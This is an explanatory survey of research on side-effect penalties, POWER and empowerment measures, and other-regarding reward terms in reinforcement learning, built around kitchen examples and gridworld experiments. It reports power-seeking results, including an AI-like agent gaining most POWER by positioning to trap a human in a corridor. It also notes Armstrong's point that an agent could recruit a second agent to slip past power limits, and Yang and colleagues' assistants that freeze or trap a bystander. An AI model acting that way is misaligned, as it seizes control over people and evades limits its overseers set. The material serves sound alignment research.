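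Most shared kitchens are not constant-sum, however. A second copy of the key would help Ana without hurting the robot. In Peanut, contaminating the kitchen made cooking impossible for the next agent, but an acting agent without an allergy only saved two steps and gained no future ability. A limit on gains in power would therefore not prevent this kind of damage. Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, their total power equals the sum of what each could get in the best case. If so, one player's power need not come at another's expense.

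### Power in a shared grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured what happens between these two extremes. The title refers to the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. They started from a definition of power due to Turner and colleagues, written POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word. For a single agent it is

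$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big]$$

The average is over random reward functions $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite. Apart from these adjustments, POWER is the self-regarding average of value functions with random rewards as the future tasks. An agent given the plain future task reward is therefore rewarded for something very close to POWER.

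In the first part of the series, Harris shows that a single agent has the most POWER in the centre of a small grid and the least in the corners. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has high POWER at every junction. As the agent becomes more far-sighted, POWER concentrates in a few central squares, which suggests that several such agents might compete for them.

To study two agents, Harris and Suo first train agent H, which stands for a human, while agent A moves at random. H learns a separate policy for each of many random reward functions. They then freeze H's policies and train A, which stands for a powerful AI, to do as well as possible against each of them. The order reflects their assumption that an AI would learn so much faster than people that, from its point of view, people would hardly change at all. H's POWER is then

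$$\text{POWER}_H(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[V_H^{\pi_H}(s\mid\pi_A)-R_H(s)\big]$$

and A's has the same form. The value function here is for the policy $\pi_H$ that H learned before A was trained. As in Alamdari and colleagues' model, it gives the return of somebody who carries on with old habits.

On a 3×3 grid, each agent can be in any of nine squares, which makes 81 joint states. When the two agents had identical reward functions, their POWERs were equal in every state, a correlation of 1, because both agents always received the same reward at the same moment. Even when their reward functions were independent, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5. H had less POWER when A stood in the centre, although the agents could pass through each other. The correlation between their POWERs rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2,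 though that threshold depends on how one mixes the identical and independent cases.

Harris and Suo then used a maze with 31 squares and 961 joint states, keeping the rewards independent. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether two agents could occupy the same square. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
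|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made short-sighted agents compete less. Both lose POWER when they stand side by side, because they get in each other's way, so they share an interest in keeping apart. In one state where the agents were adjacent, letting A block H lowered H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640.

Far-sighted agents competed more when they could block each other. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and A had its highest POWER when H was inside it and A was close enough to block the exit. This effect appeared fairly suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9. Harris adds, in a reply to a reader, that A would have to give up some of its options to stand at the mouth of the corridor. A has more POWER if it keeps those options, but being able to trap H is still valuable.

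The corridor is the best evidence in these experiments for limiting an agent's own power. A penalty on gains in POWER would discourage A from moving to where it could trap H, so it would apply before any harm happened. This is an inference, because Harris and Suo did not train an agent with such a penalty.

The correlations are weaker evidence. A correlation of −0.45 means that A's POWER accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in H's ($0.45^2\approx0.2$). Some of the remaining variation depends on H's own position, which a limit on A could not change, so we can't infer from the correlation how much protection a limit would provide. But the correlation is consistent with there being many states in which both agents have little POWER.

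Two features of the set-up probably also exaggerate the conflict. First, each reward is assigned to a pair of positions, so H faces a completely new set of rewards whenever A takes a step. In a kitchen, the robot can walk from the sink to the stove without changing what every dish is worth to Ana. Second, H never adapts to A, whereas Ana would learn to stay out of the corridor.

Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They acknowledge that their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while real-world rewards are often sparse, with a few very large ones. In early tests, they found that the results also depended fairly strongly on how A behaved while H was learning. They think that competition by default is robust, but say it would be good news if they were wrong.

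When A and H have identical goals, however, whatever makes A more powerful makes H more powerful too, so limiting A would make H worse off. A limit on an agent's power therefore protects us if its goals have little to do with ours, but makes us worse off if it is on our side.

It may also be unclear what should count as more power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that the claim may have limited predictive use because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. For example, a laundry key and a bicycle key give access to different things. POWER can rank them only relative to a chosen probability distribution over goals, and a different distribution could reverse the order.

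### Turner's estimates and later doubts

In 2020, at the end of a series of essays about impact, Turner published probabilities for the main claims. Turner gave the catastrophic convergence conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, Turner thought it 85% likely that an agent which pursues its goal without gaining power would avoid catastrophe, which makes the chance that both claims hold about 60%. But Turner gave only a 25% chance that there is a simple formula that solves the problem of avoiding catastrophe. For agents less capable than humans, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects across an extremely wide range of real tasks.

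Another estimate of 65% is the probability that penalising a superhuman agent for becoming better at its own goal works better than penalising it for becoming better at other goals. A very clever agent might find a way to become far better at its own goal without changing its measured ability to do something else, such as staying switched on. Penalising it for becoming better at its own goal closes that loophole.

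Both options in this comparison concern only the agent itself, so the estimate doesn't help decide whether a reward should count Ana's return. The version Turner preferred would even do worse in the example with the key. If the robot's own goal is to make soup, a laundry key doesn't help it do that, so it can keep the key without penalty. This version targets agents that might seize power and was never a good fit for ordinary side effects.

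Two years later, Turner had lost faith in the approach. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) calls AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, and regrets not stopping work on impact measures much earlier. Turner doesn't base this on a new technical objection, but describes becoming more optimistic about a different line of research and only then admitting to having had little hope for several older ones, including AUP. Turner's change of mind is still evidence, since few people knew the method better, but it gives readers no particular flaw to check. The remark is also about AGI, so it doesn't rule out the earlier estimate for less capable agents. In the same essay, Turner admires how AUP produced cautious behaviour in complicated environments by preserving the ability to pursue a single random objective.

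Turner raises a more specific doubt in a note now at the top of Stavrianos's article on Turner's website. He warns that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. In training, rewards often act more like a setting for how strongly the agent learns from each experience. If that is right, calculations like the one for the key show which behaviour earns the most reward, but a trained robot may still end up with a different goal. The doubt applies equally to reward terms that value other agents' future return. By 2024 Turner thought AUP might one day help language-model agents learn to check with people before taking high-impact actions, but he added that simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

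The researcher Stuart Armstrong has a different objection to limits on an agent's own power. An agent can build or recruit a second agent to pursue its goal, and a measure of what the first agent can do may leave out the abilities it has given the second. A term for Ana's return does not have this particular gap, because she is locked out of the laundry room whichever robot has the key.

Krakovna doubts that any measure of impact can be useful without drawing on human values. In the interview with AXRP, Krakovna credits this point to the researcher Rohin Shah and illustrates it with Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool while walking past. People may not care if the bucket held ordinary water, but they would if somebody had spent the morning mixing pool chemicals in it. The agent's own power might be the same in both cases.

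## What the agent must know about other people's goals

A robot can learn through practice what it is able to do. Krakovna and colleagues estimated the future task reward with a neural network that learns about several possible goals from every move, whether or not the agent is pursuing any of them. The network needs no information about the people around the agent.

To use an other-regarding term, an agent needs information that this kind of practice does not supply: what other people might want, how likely each possibility is, and how well those people could manage in each state the agent might leave behind. Alamdari and colleagues represent all of this as a distribution over value functions. In most of their experiments, though, the acting agent is certain which function is right, and in the doll experiment it considers only a handful. They chose such simple distributions to make the results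 easier to explain. The experiments therefore show how the term works only when the agent's information is correct.

### One cook in ten

In the Peanut experiment, the robot knew that the next cook had an allergy. Suppose instead that it assigns the allergy a probability of 0.1. As before, cleaning the contaminated kitchen takes one step, while disinfecting it takes two and makes it safe for everyone. The next meal is worth −6 to a cook who can make it, and the designer has capped the value of an impossible meal at −26. Both caring coefficients are 1, and there is no discounting. The table gives the robot's total reward from this point on.

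| What the robot does | Expected return | Worst case | Either version, if the allergy is missing from the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the kitchen as it is | −26 | −26 | −26 |
| Cleans | −1 − 8 = −9 | −1 − 26 = −27 | −1 − 6 = −7 |
| Disinfects | −2 − 6 = −8 | −2 − 6 = −8 | −2 − 6 = −8 |

With the expected return, the robot disinfects, but only just. Let $p$ be the probability of an allergy and $D$ the difference between a possible and an impossible meal, here 20. Disinfecting instead of cleaning costs one step and saves $\alpha_2\,p\,D$ on average, so it pays when

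$$p>\frac{1}{\alpha_2 D}$$

The threshold here is 5%. The robot doesn't need an accurate estimate, since it would act the same way at 6% as at 60%. But the threshold depends on the cap, which the designer may have chosen only to keep the values finite. With a cap of −11, the threshold would be 20%, and the robot would clean and stop.

The worst-case version also makes the robot disinfect, but it can fail the nine in ten cooks who need only a clean kitchen. If disinfecting took 25 steps, it would no longer be worth the effort, and cleaning alone wouldn't improve the worst case, so the robot would leave the kitchen as it is. Nobody could then cook, although one step of cleaning would have been enough for most people. If the robot used the expected return instead, it would at least clean.

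If the allergy is missing from the distribution, the robot cleans and stops under either version, just as it would with the self-regarding term. Raising $\alpha_2$ doesn't help because disinfecting appears to benefit no one. Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, writing that an inaccurate distribution may encourage behaviour that "fails to accommodate others or is actually harmful". For example, a robot that wrongly expects the next person to bake could heat an oven that somebody is about to clean.

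The robot could also ask whether disinfecting is necessary. If it knew the answer in advance, it would clean nine times out of ten and disinfect otherwise, for an average total of −7.1. That is only 0.9 better than always disinfecting, so asking is worth less than one step. When a precaution lowers the total this little, the robot gains much more from knowing that it might be necessary than from knowing whether it is.

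### Learning goals from behaviour

One way to estimate the distribution is to watch people. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain what somebody does. It assumes that people act more or less as their goals require, that the true goal is among the candidates, and that different goals lead to visibly different behaviour. But a student who scrubs the counter before cooking may have an allergy or may just like a clean counter, and only the student with the allergy needs the robot to disinfect. The robot would also have to learn from earlier evenings, since the next cook arrives only after it has finished. It couldn't learn from a student who has stopped using the kitchen because of the peanut traces.

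Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested what happens when the list of candidate goals is wrong. A simulated person tried to reach a square on a small grid but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. An assistant could move the blocks but did not know the goal, so it kept a probability for each candidate and updated it after each of the person's moves. With four blocks surrounding the person and two candidate goals, the person always succeeded if the true goal was one of the two, but succeeded 55% of the time if it was not. The success rate was no better, at 50%, when the assistant treated every square as a candidate.

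In the failed trials, the assistant had put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues, and neither did anything useful again. Success depended a good deal on the layout, with rates of 92% and 90% when the person started in a corner behind two blocks.

People can also tell the agent directly when it has done something wrong. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects, because this would depend on the variety of situations in which people corrected it. They expected a built-in reward to be more reliable, and suggested using it as a starting point that human feedback could then refine.

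### Standing in someone else's place

An agent can also apply its own value function to another person's situation. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that does this. It learns its own Q-values in the usual way, using a neural network. It then imagines the same scene with itself and the other agent in each other's places, and asks how much return it could get from there. A second network learns to combine the two, aiming at

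$$\sigma\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]+(1-\sigma)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\tilde s',a')$$

where $\tilde s'$ is the next state with the places swapped and $\sigma$ is the agent's *selfishness*. At $\sigma=1$ this is ordinary Q-learning. The agent acts on the second network.

In one of the experiments, a robot shares a gridworld with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 for each step it stays working. When they collide, the one above or to the right harms the other, and a harmed cat leaves the grid. A fully selfish robot often harmed the cat, which also removed the only danger to itself. Less selfish robots took longer to learn, but they harmed the cat less and eventually learned to survive without harming it. For this, they only needed to find out that collisions were bad for robots, and nobody had to tell them that collisions are bad for cats.

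Swapping places corrects one mistake of the self-regarding term. In the doll experiment, agent 1 would have considered the walk from somebody else's door. But the method again assumes that the other agent is similar to the first. A robot that imagines itself as the next cook in Peanut still has no allergy, so it would see no reason to disinfect.

Bussmann and colleagues discuss this problem. Physical damage may be bad for most bodies, but a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into the wall, which would harm a cat. They also programmed the swap by hand and gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight. They suggest, among other things, letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss. In the kitchen example, this would reveal the allergy only after somebody had a reaction.

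### Protecting what people can do

Some researchers have tried to avoid the question of what people want by protecting their ability to do things in general. One way to measure this is empowerment, the quantity that Amodei and colleagues considered limiting in the agent itself. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,S_T\mid s)$$

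Here $S_T$ is the state after $T$ steps, and $I$ is the *mutual information*, the number of bits the actions reveal about that state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. If Ana can choose among four rooms, she has 2 bits. If a trolley blocks two of the doors, she has 1 bit. A second door into one of the same rooms would not increase her empowerment.

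Du and colleagues gave their assistant an auxiliary reward for the person's empowerment. In the grid with four blocks, the person then reached the goal every time, without the assistant needing a list of possible goals. This was safer than relying on a wrong list, but reaching the goal took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant inferred the goal from a correct list of two.

The weight given to empowerment also matters. In the same paper's experiments with a spacecraft-landing game, an assistant that weighted empowerment too heavily kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

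*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) introduces a simpler measure called *choice*, which counts the states another agent can reach within a certain number of steps under its usual policy. Choice differs from empowerment when chance is involved. If a lift stops at a random floor, Ana could end up in many places but can't control which, so she has plenty of choice and no empowerment. Choice has the advantage that a helper can estimate it by watching how the world changes, without knowing which actions the other agent took.

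In a game of tag, three helpers trained on a related measure of choice protected another player from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the player's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the choice measure gave constant feedback, while the player's reward changed mainly when it was caught. In another test, a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to a corridor containing the other agent's goal. The agent would have had fewer directions to move in inside the corridor, so the helper preserved its choice by keeping it from its goal.

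Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made empowerment practical in larger environments. Their *effective empowerment* $\mathcal E_{\text{eff}}$ drops the maximum and measures the influence people have when they act as they actually do. In this respect it resembles a value function for somebody's real habits. They also proved a link with reward. For an agent that looks far enough ahead,

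$$\sqrt{\mathcal E_{\text{eff}}}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{e}\,\mathcal J$$

where $\mathcal J$ is the person's average return, $\kappa$ measures how consistently the person picks better actions, and $e$ is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average return.

But the average covers reward functions spread evenly over all states, much as the future task reward draws goals uniformly. The proof gives no guarantee to a particular person with an unusual need, because the average can be high even when that person's return is low. It also assumes that every state can be reached.

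The main practical test was *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated human. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new method, 69 when the assistant moved at random and 39 when it tried to infer the human's reward. The pair scored only 5 with Du and colleagues' earlier method, so a method that works on a small grid can do worse than random movement in a busier setting.

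An agent using these methods doesn't need to know people's goals, but it must still know their abilities. None of the methods would solve the allergy problem by itself, because an allergy affects what a person can do as well as what the person wants. A robot that believes anyone can cook in a clean kitchen will detect no loss of empowerment if it cleans without disinfecting. The assistant in Du and colleagues' grid had to know that the person could step onto any free neighbouring square, and the one in Myers and colleagues' method has to observe the human's actions.

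### What a count of options misses

Krakovna and colleagues object that empowerment does not reflect the loss of an option when another replaces it. In their example, an agent replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase. This destroys the vase, but the number of states the agent can reach may stay the same, so a penalty for reduced empowerment would not apply. Their objection concerns the agent's own empowerment, but it also holds for other people's. If a robot locks Ana out of her study and unlocks the boiler room, she can still choose among four rooms. A sum of value functions would reflect the loss of the study if it includes a task she does there.

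A count of options can also include control that nobody wants. Alamdari and colleagues raise this as a concern about Du and colleagues' method. Suppose the kitchen has a broken stove that could make any of eight dishes, and a broken panel of four coloured lamps. Repairing the stove would give the next cook 3 bits of empowerment. Repairing the lamps would give 4 bits, because they can be on or off in 16 combinations. A robot with time for only one repair would therefore fix the lamps and leave the cook without a working stove.

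People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant to prevent this, but a measure that rewards the assistant for keeping options open gives it a reason to try.

As with the vase and the leaf, a designer could give more weight to what people care about, but that requires knowing their goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

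### From gridworlds to coding assistants

Researchers began to train language models with this idea in 2025. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) studies assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write long passages based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, and the programmer then has to repair them. Writing code that is easy to predict gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant may as well write it. The method therefore trains the assistant to keep writing while the text is predictable and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

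To find that point, a language model estimates the probability $\hat\pi$ of each possible continuation of a program. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation for which

$$-\log\hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{code so far})<\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold that the designer sets. This uses a rough upper bound on empowerment, not empowerment itself. It needs no information about anybody's goals and no human feedback. Even the training programs came from another language model.

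In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to the same model without the training, which was limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, against 6.2% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long and came less often, so participants may have just liked being interrupted less. Tests with a simulated programmer suggest that this isn't the only reason. Limiting the untrained model to 10 tokens brought its acceptance rate close to the trained one's in some cases, but the simulated programmer still solved fewer problems with the untrained model. All the tasks were competition puzzles, where a wrong suggestion affects only the person who accepts it.

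Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, return to the question of what to measure. They criticise the standard definition of empowerment because it has no clear connection to achieving goals. In their version, the robot considers a wide range of goals a person might have, without guessing which one the person actually has. For each goal $g$, it estimates $C_g(s)$, the probability that the person will achieve it, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

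$$\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

with $\zeta$ above 1, and 2 as the suggested value. The exponent favours options that people can rely on. Ignoring delay, two dishes that always succeed give a cook 1 bit of power, while four dishes that each fail half the time give 0 bits.

This partly solves the problem with the lamps. A goal can be a whole set of states, such as every state in which the soup is ready, so the designer does not need a separate goal for each pattern of lights. But somebody must decide which goals to include. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing them from what language models have learned about human goals in general. Krakovna and colleagues' objection still applies, because the formula depends only on how achievable the goals are, not on which goals they are, so replacing Ana's study with an equally accessible boiler room would leave her power unchanged.

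It also matters whose power the agent protects. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that empowering one user can disempower a bystander.

Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper. Their robot would need a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, including their mistakes and their expectations of others. In the kitchen, the robot would have to predict what the next student would do if they wanted soup. If the model includes the student's allergy, the robot predicts that the student can't make soup in a kitchen that has only been cleaned, so disinfecting it increases the student's power. If the model describes an average student instead, the robot stops after cleaning and doesn't disinfect.

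## Which people count, and how much

A designer who includes a term for other people's future return must decide whom to count and how much weight to give each person. A term for the agent's own future tasks doesn't require these difficult decisions.

But the robot then protects people only to the extent that their needs resemble its own, so its hardware in effect determines how much each person counts. If a household replaces its robot with a taller one, the shorter residents lose some protection, even though nobody has changed the reward. The place-swapping method of Bussmann and colleagues has a similar bias, because the agent projects its own rewards onto others.

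### A little care and too much

Alamdari and colleagues varied the caring coefficient in a gridworld called Craft-World. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step. The first agent can leave with the key, which makes the second agent's task impossible, or put it in one of two storage places. It can also bring spare wood and a spare hammer to the factory for the second agent, but it receives an extra penalty of 12 for leaving the wood there.

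The researchers trained the first agent 700 times, raising the weight on the second agent's return from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At a weight of 0, the first agent took the key away. Just above 0, it returned the key on its way out. This lowered its own return little or not at all and helped the second agent a great deal. At higher weights, it left the key near the door where the second agent would come in, and eventually it carried the extra materials too. The second agent gained less from this than the first agent lost, so their average reward fell.

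The fall follows from the formula. Without discounting, the first agent maximises its own return plus $\alpha_2$ times the second agent's. At a weight of 1, this sum is the two agents' total return, so no other weight can produce a higher total. At a weight of 7, the first agent would take six extra steps to save the second agent one step.

But weighting agents equally does not determine which of them should bear a loss. The 2021 preprint also tests a version in which both agents work at the same time, and the first receives a share of the second's rewards as they arrive. The second agent follows a fixed routine, and neither can bring extra materials.

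| Weight on the second agent | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives the second agent's return a weight below 1/90, it leaves with the key. Above 1/90, it returns the key, because doing so takes one step and saves the second agent 90 steps. Above 1, it lets the second agent use the key first. The first agent then waits 8 steps and saves the second agent 8, so raising the weight above 1 changes only who waits.

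Any weight above about 0.011 gave the best total in this experiment, so a designer had a lot of room for error in choosing it. The range was this wide because an action that barely reduced an agent's own return prevented a very large loss, and the agents had no opportunities to help others at a large loss to themselves.

### A fence and a mail room

When the sum includes more people, helping one can hurt another. In a second gridworld from the 2024 paper, the learning agent and two neighbours, Alice and Bob, walk to the same exit, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she receives a penalty of 20 if somebody walks through it. The learning agent gives itself and Bob a weight of 1 each.

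The learner walks through the garden if Alice's weight is 0 and around it if her weight is 1. If her weight is 10, the learner also builds a fence, which costs 50 and forces Bob to take the longer path.

Presumably Bob would otherwise have walked through the garden, so the fence saves Alice 20. With a weight of 10, the learner counts this as 200, which outweighs both the fence and Bob's detour. The fence becomes worthwhile once Alice's weight exceeds 2.5 plus a twentieth of the number of extra steps Bob takes. Without the weights, the fence leaves the three of them at least 30 worse off in total.

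The sum counted Bob at full weight, but he still ended up worse off because the learner weighed his loss against Alice's gain. If the term had counted only losses relative to the initial state, the learner would have had no reason to build the fence, because Alice's improvement over that state would not have counted.

In the mail room experiment, the learner unlocks the mail room, collects a package and leaves the key in one of three places. Five other agents, A to E, may want a package later. They have equal weights but can enter different rooms, and Alamdari and colleagues reward the learner for the share of them who can reach the key.

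| Weight on the others | Where the learner leaves the key | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest place | C and D (40%) |
| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C and D (80%) |
| 25 | The common area, far away | All five |

Agent E has the same weight as the other agents but is the last to benefit, because E can enter only the common area. Including E is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1 step to the learner at a weight of 5, and 5 steps at a weight of 25. The extra walk must therefore take between one and five steps. People with unusual needs often take more effort to accommodate, so an agent that weights everyone equally may still leave them out first. To protect E, the designer has to raise the weight on everyone or on E alone.

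A version that considered only the learner's own future would do worse here. The learner can enter every room, so it could use the key equally well in any of the three places and would leave it in Room 1 at any weight. This is inferred from the formula; the researchers did not run that version in the mail room.

The weights themselves do not carry over to other settings. A weight of 25 was enough because the common area was at most five steps further away, but E might need a much higher weight in a larger building.

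### When one person's steps count for more

The caring coefficients also have to make different agents' returns comparable. Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation, because agents may receive rewards on very different scales and coefficients that correct for this may be hard to find.

Even the table for the two agents who work at the same time depends on such a choice. The second agent's −123 includes a penalty of 100 for failing to make its box. If the researchers had set that penalty at 10, the second agent would have scored −33 with or without the key. The first agent would then have had no reason to return the key at any weight up to 1.

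Watching how people behave doesn't tell us how large one person's rewards are compared with another's. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best behaviour unchanged but can change which policy has the highest total reward for the group. If Ben takes the shortest route to the knife, we can't tell whether his reward for each step is −1 or −3.

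The earlier knife example shows how much this matters. Ana's values for the drawer, the stove and the windowsill are −4, −1 and −7, and Ben's are −9, −10 and −7. The table shows four ways of adding them up.

| Where the robot leaves the knife | Sum of returns | Sum if Ben's steps cost 3 | Sum after rescaling each person from 0 to 1 | Points by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the drawer | −13 | −31 | 0.83 | 2 |
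| Beside the stove | −11 | −31 | 1 | 2 |
| On the windowsill | −14 | −28 | 1 | 2 |

The robot leaves the knife beside the stove if the penalty per step is 1 for both of them, but puts it on the windowsill if Ben's penalty is 3, even though Ben behaves the same way in both cases.

Rescaling sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. This removes the effect of the units, but it also treats Ana's stake of six steps as equal to Ben's stake of three, and the result is a tie. The last column uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each person's favourite 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. Ana and Ben rank the three places in opposite orders, so every place gets the same score.

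Rankings are more useful with more people and more options. *Policy Aggregation* adapts several voting rules to reinforcement learning, where listing every policy in order is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. It instead measures what share of all possible policies a person likes less than a given one. One of its rules lets any group with a given percentage of the people veto the same percentage of the policies. These rules need no common scale, but they ignore how strongly people feel, so an allergic reaction and a slightly longer walk would count the same if each were somebody's last choice.

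Looking only at the worst-off person also requires comparing people's values. With the original values, the robot would follow that rule by leaving the knife on the windowsill. If each of Ana's steps lowered her value by 3, her values would be −12, −3 and −21. The robot would then leave the knife beside the stove, where the lowest value is Ben's −10.

Heitzig and Potham build a common scale into their measure of power. A person's capability to achieve a goal always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the sum by having enormous rewards. Philosophers call such a person a "utility monster". The robot then combines the power $I_h$ of each person $h$, measured in bits, into

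$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. Say Ana and Ben can each choose between two dishes that always succeed, so that each has 1 bit. With $\xi=1$, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and $P$ is 0. If the robot leaves Ana with one dish, her part of the sum rises to 1. Even if it gives Ben a thousand dishes, his part can't fall below zero, so the sum stays above 1 and $P$ drops. No gain for Ben can make up for taking away Ana's last choice.

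Two other people with 1 bit each could make up for Ana's loss if they gained enough, but a higher $\xi$ protects her against larger groups. With $\xi=2$, the robot could not justify taking away her last choice by empowering three such people. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights.

Their rule also requires anonymity, so swapping Ana's and Ben's levels of power doesn't change the result, and no individual has a caring coefficient. The designer can still affect the result through the list of goals. If the list splits Ana's "soup" into tomato soup and leek soup, and she can make both, she appears more powerful and the robot gives her less attention. Heitzig and Potham also leave open who counts as human, which they expect to become a problem in very large settings.

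A term that guards the agent's own future tasks is simpler in this respect. All its value functions belong to one agent, so it requires comparisons between tasks but not between people.

### Coefficients that do harm

Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set a coefficient to harm people. Such a setting could be hard to notice. In Craft-World, an agent that gives the second agent a weight of 0 already leaves with the key. An agent with a negative weight would do the same, so we couldn't tell from this behavior whether its designer had forgotten the second agent or wanted to stop it.

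Negative weights also have ordinary uses. In the version of the term that counts skills, the researchers imagine a deer that can eat the plants in a vegetable garden. An agent that gives this skill a negative weight may build a fence. The formula would work the same way against a housemate whom the robot's owner wants to keep out of the kitchen.

Even when every weight is positive, a designer can treat people unfairly by giving some people more weight than others. The 2021 preprint suggests testing a finished policy in many varied simulations before using it, but acknowledges that this is not foolproof.

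A term that guards the robot's own future tasks is harder to use against a particular person. If the term had a negative weight, the robot would damage its own future abilities and hurt anyone who depends on the same things. To target Ben, the designer would have to choose future tasks that matter mainly to Ben.

### A bystander outside the reward

An assistant can also harm people because its designer built it to help somebody else. Yang and colleagues tested this in Disempower-Grid, a set of small gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, receive a reward of 1 and get a new goal elsewhere. Walls and boxes stand in their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

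The researchers trained assistants for two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, meaning the user's influence over what happens next. The other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. For each set of abilities, the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a random one would have.

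| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without taking up space itself | 31% | 58% |
| The same, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the assistants that could move any box, and it was widest when they could also freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on one goal treats the bystander's movements as noise that might get in the user's way, and that freezing the bystander removes this noise. An assistant that maximises empowerment already assumes in its calculation that the bystander moves at random, so it plans for those movements and has less reason to prevent them.

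Giving the assistant more abilities did not always increase harm. When it maximised the user's empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% once it could move any box. The researchers think this is because it had more ways to help the user and was less likely to hurt the bystander by accident.

In the layouts with the most disempowerment, the assistants caused it in different ways. One assistant, which could only push boxes, ended up on the bystander's goal. Another could move any box but never freed a bystander who started trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there.

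These percentages depend on the choice of baseline, as the trapped bystander shows. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander, so leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment by comparison, though it would count as no change if the baseline were having no assistant at all. The table therefore mixes harm with failure to help. It also records how often the bystander lost influence but not how much, and the layouts deliberately start the user where boxes can trap them. The results show that this kind of harm can happen under many conditions, but we can't use them to estimate how often it would happen in a home or an office.

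Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In 106 of 110 new layouts, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Giving both people equal weight increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less.

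Whether this is an improvement depends on whom the assistant should serve, and the researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Someone who pays for a personal assistant may not want it to give strangers equal weight. The method is also harder to use with several bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each can take.

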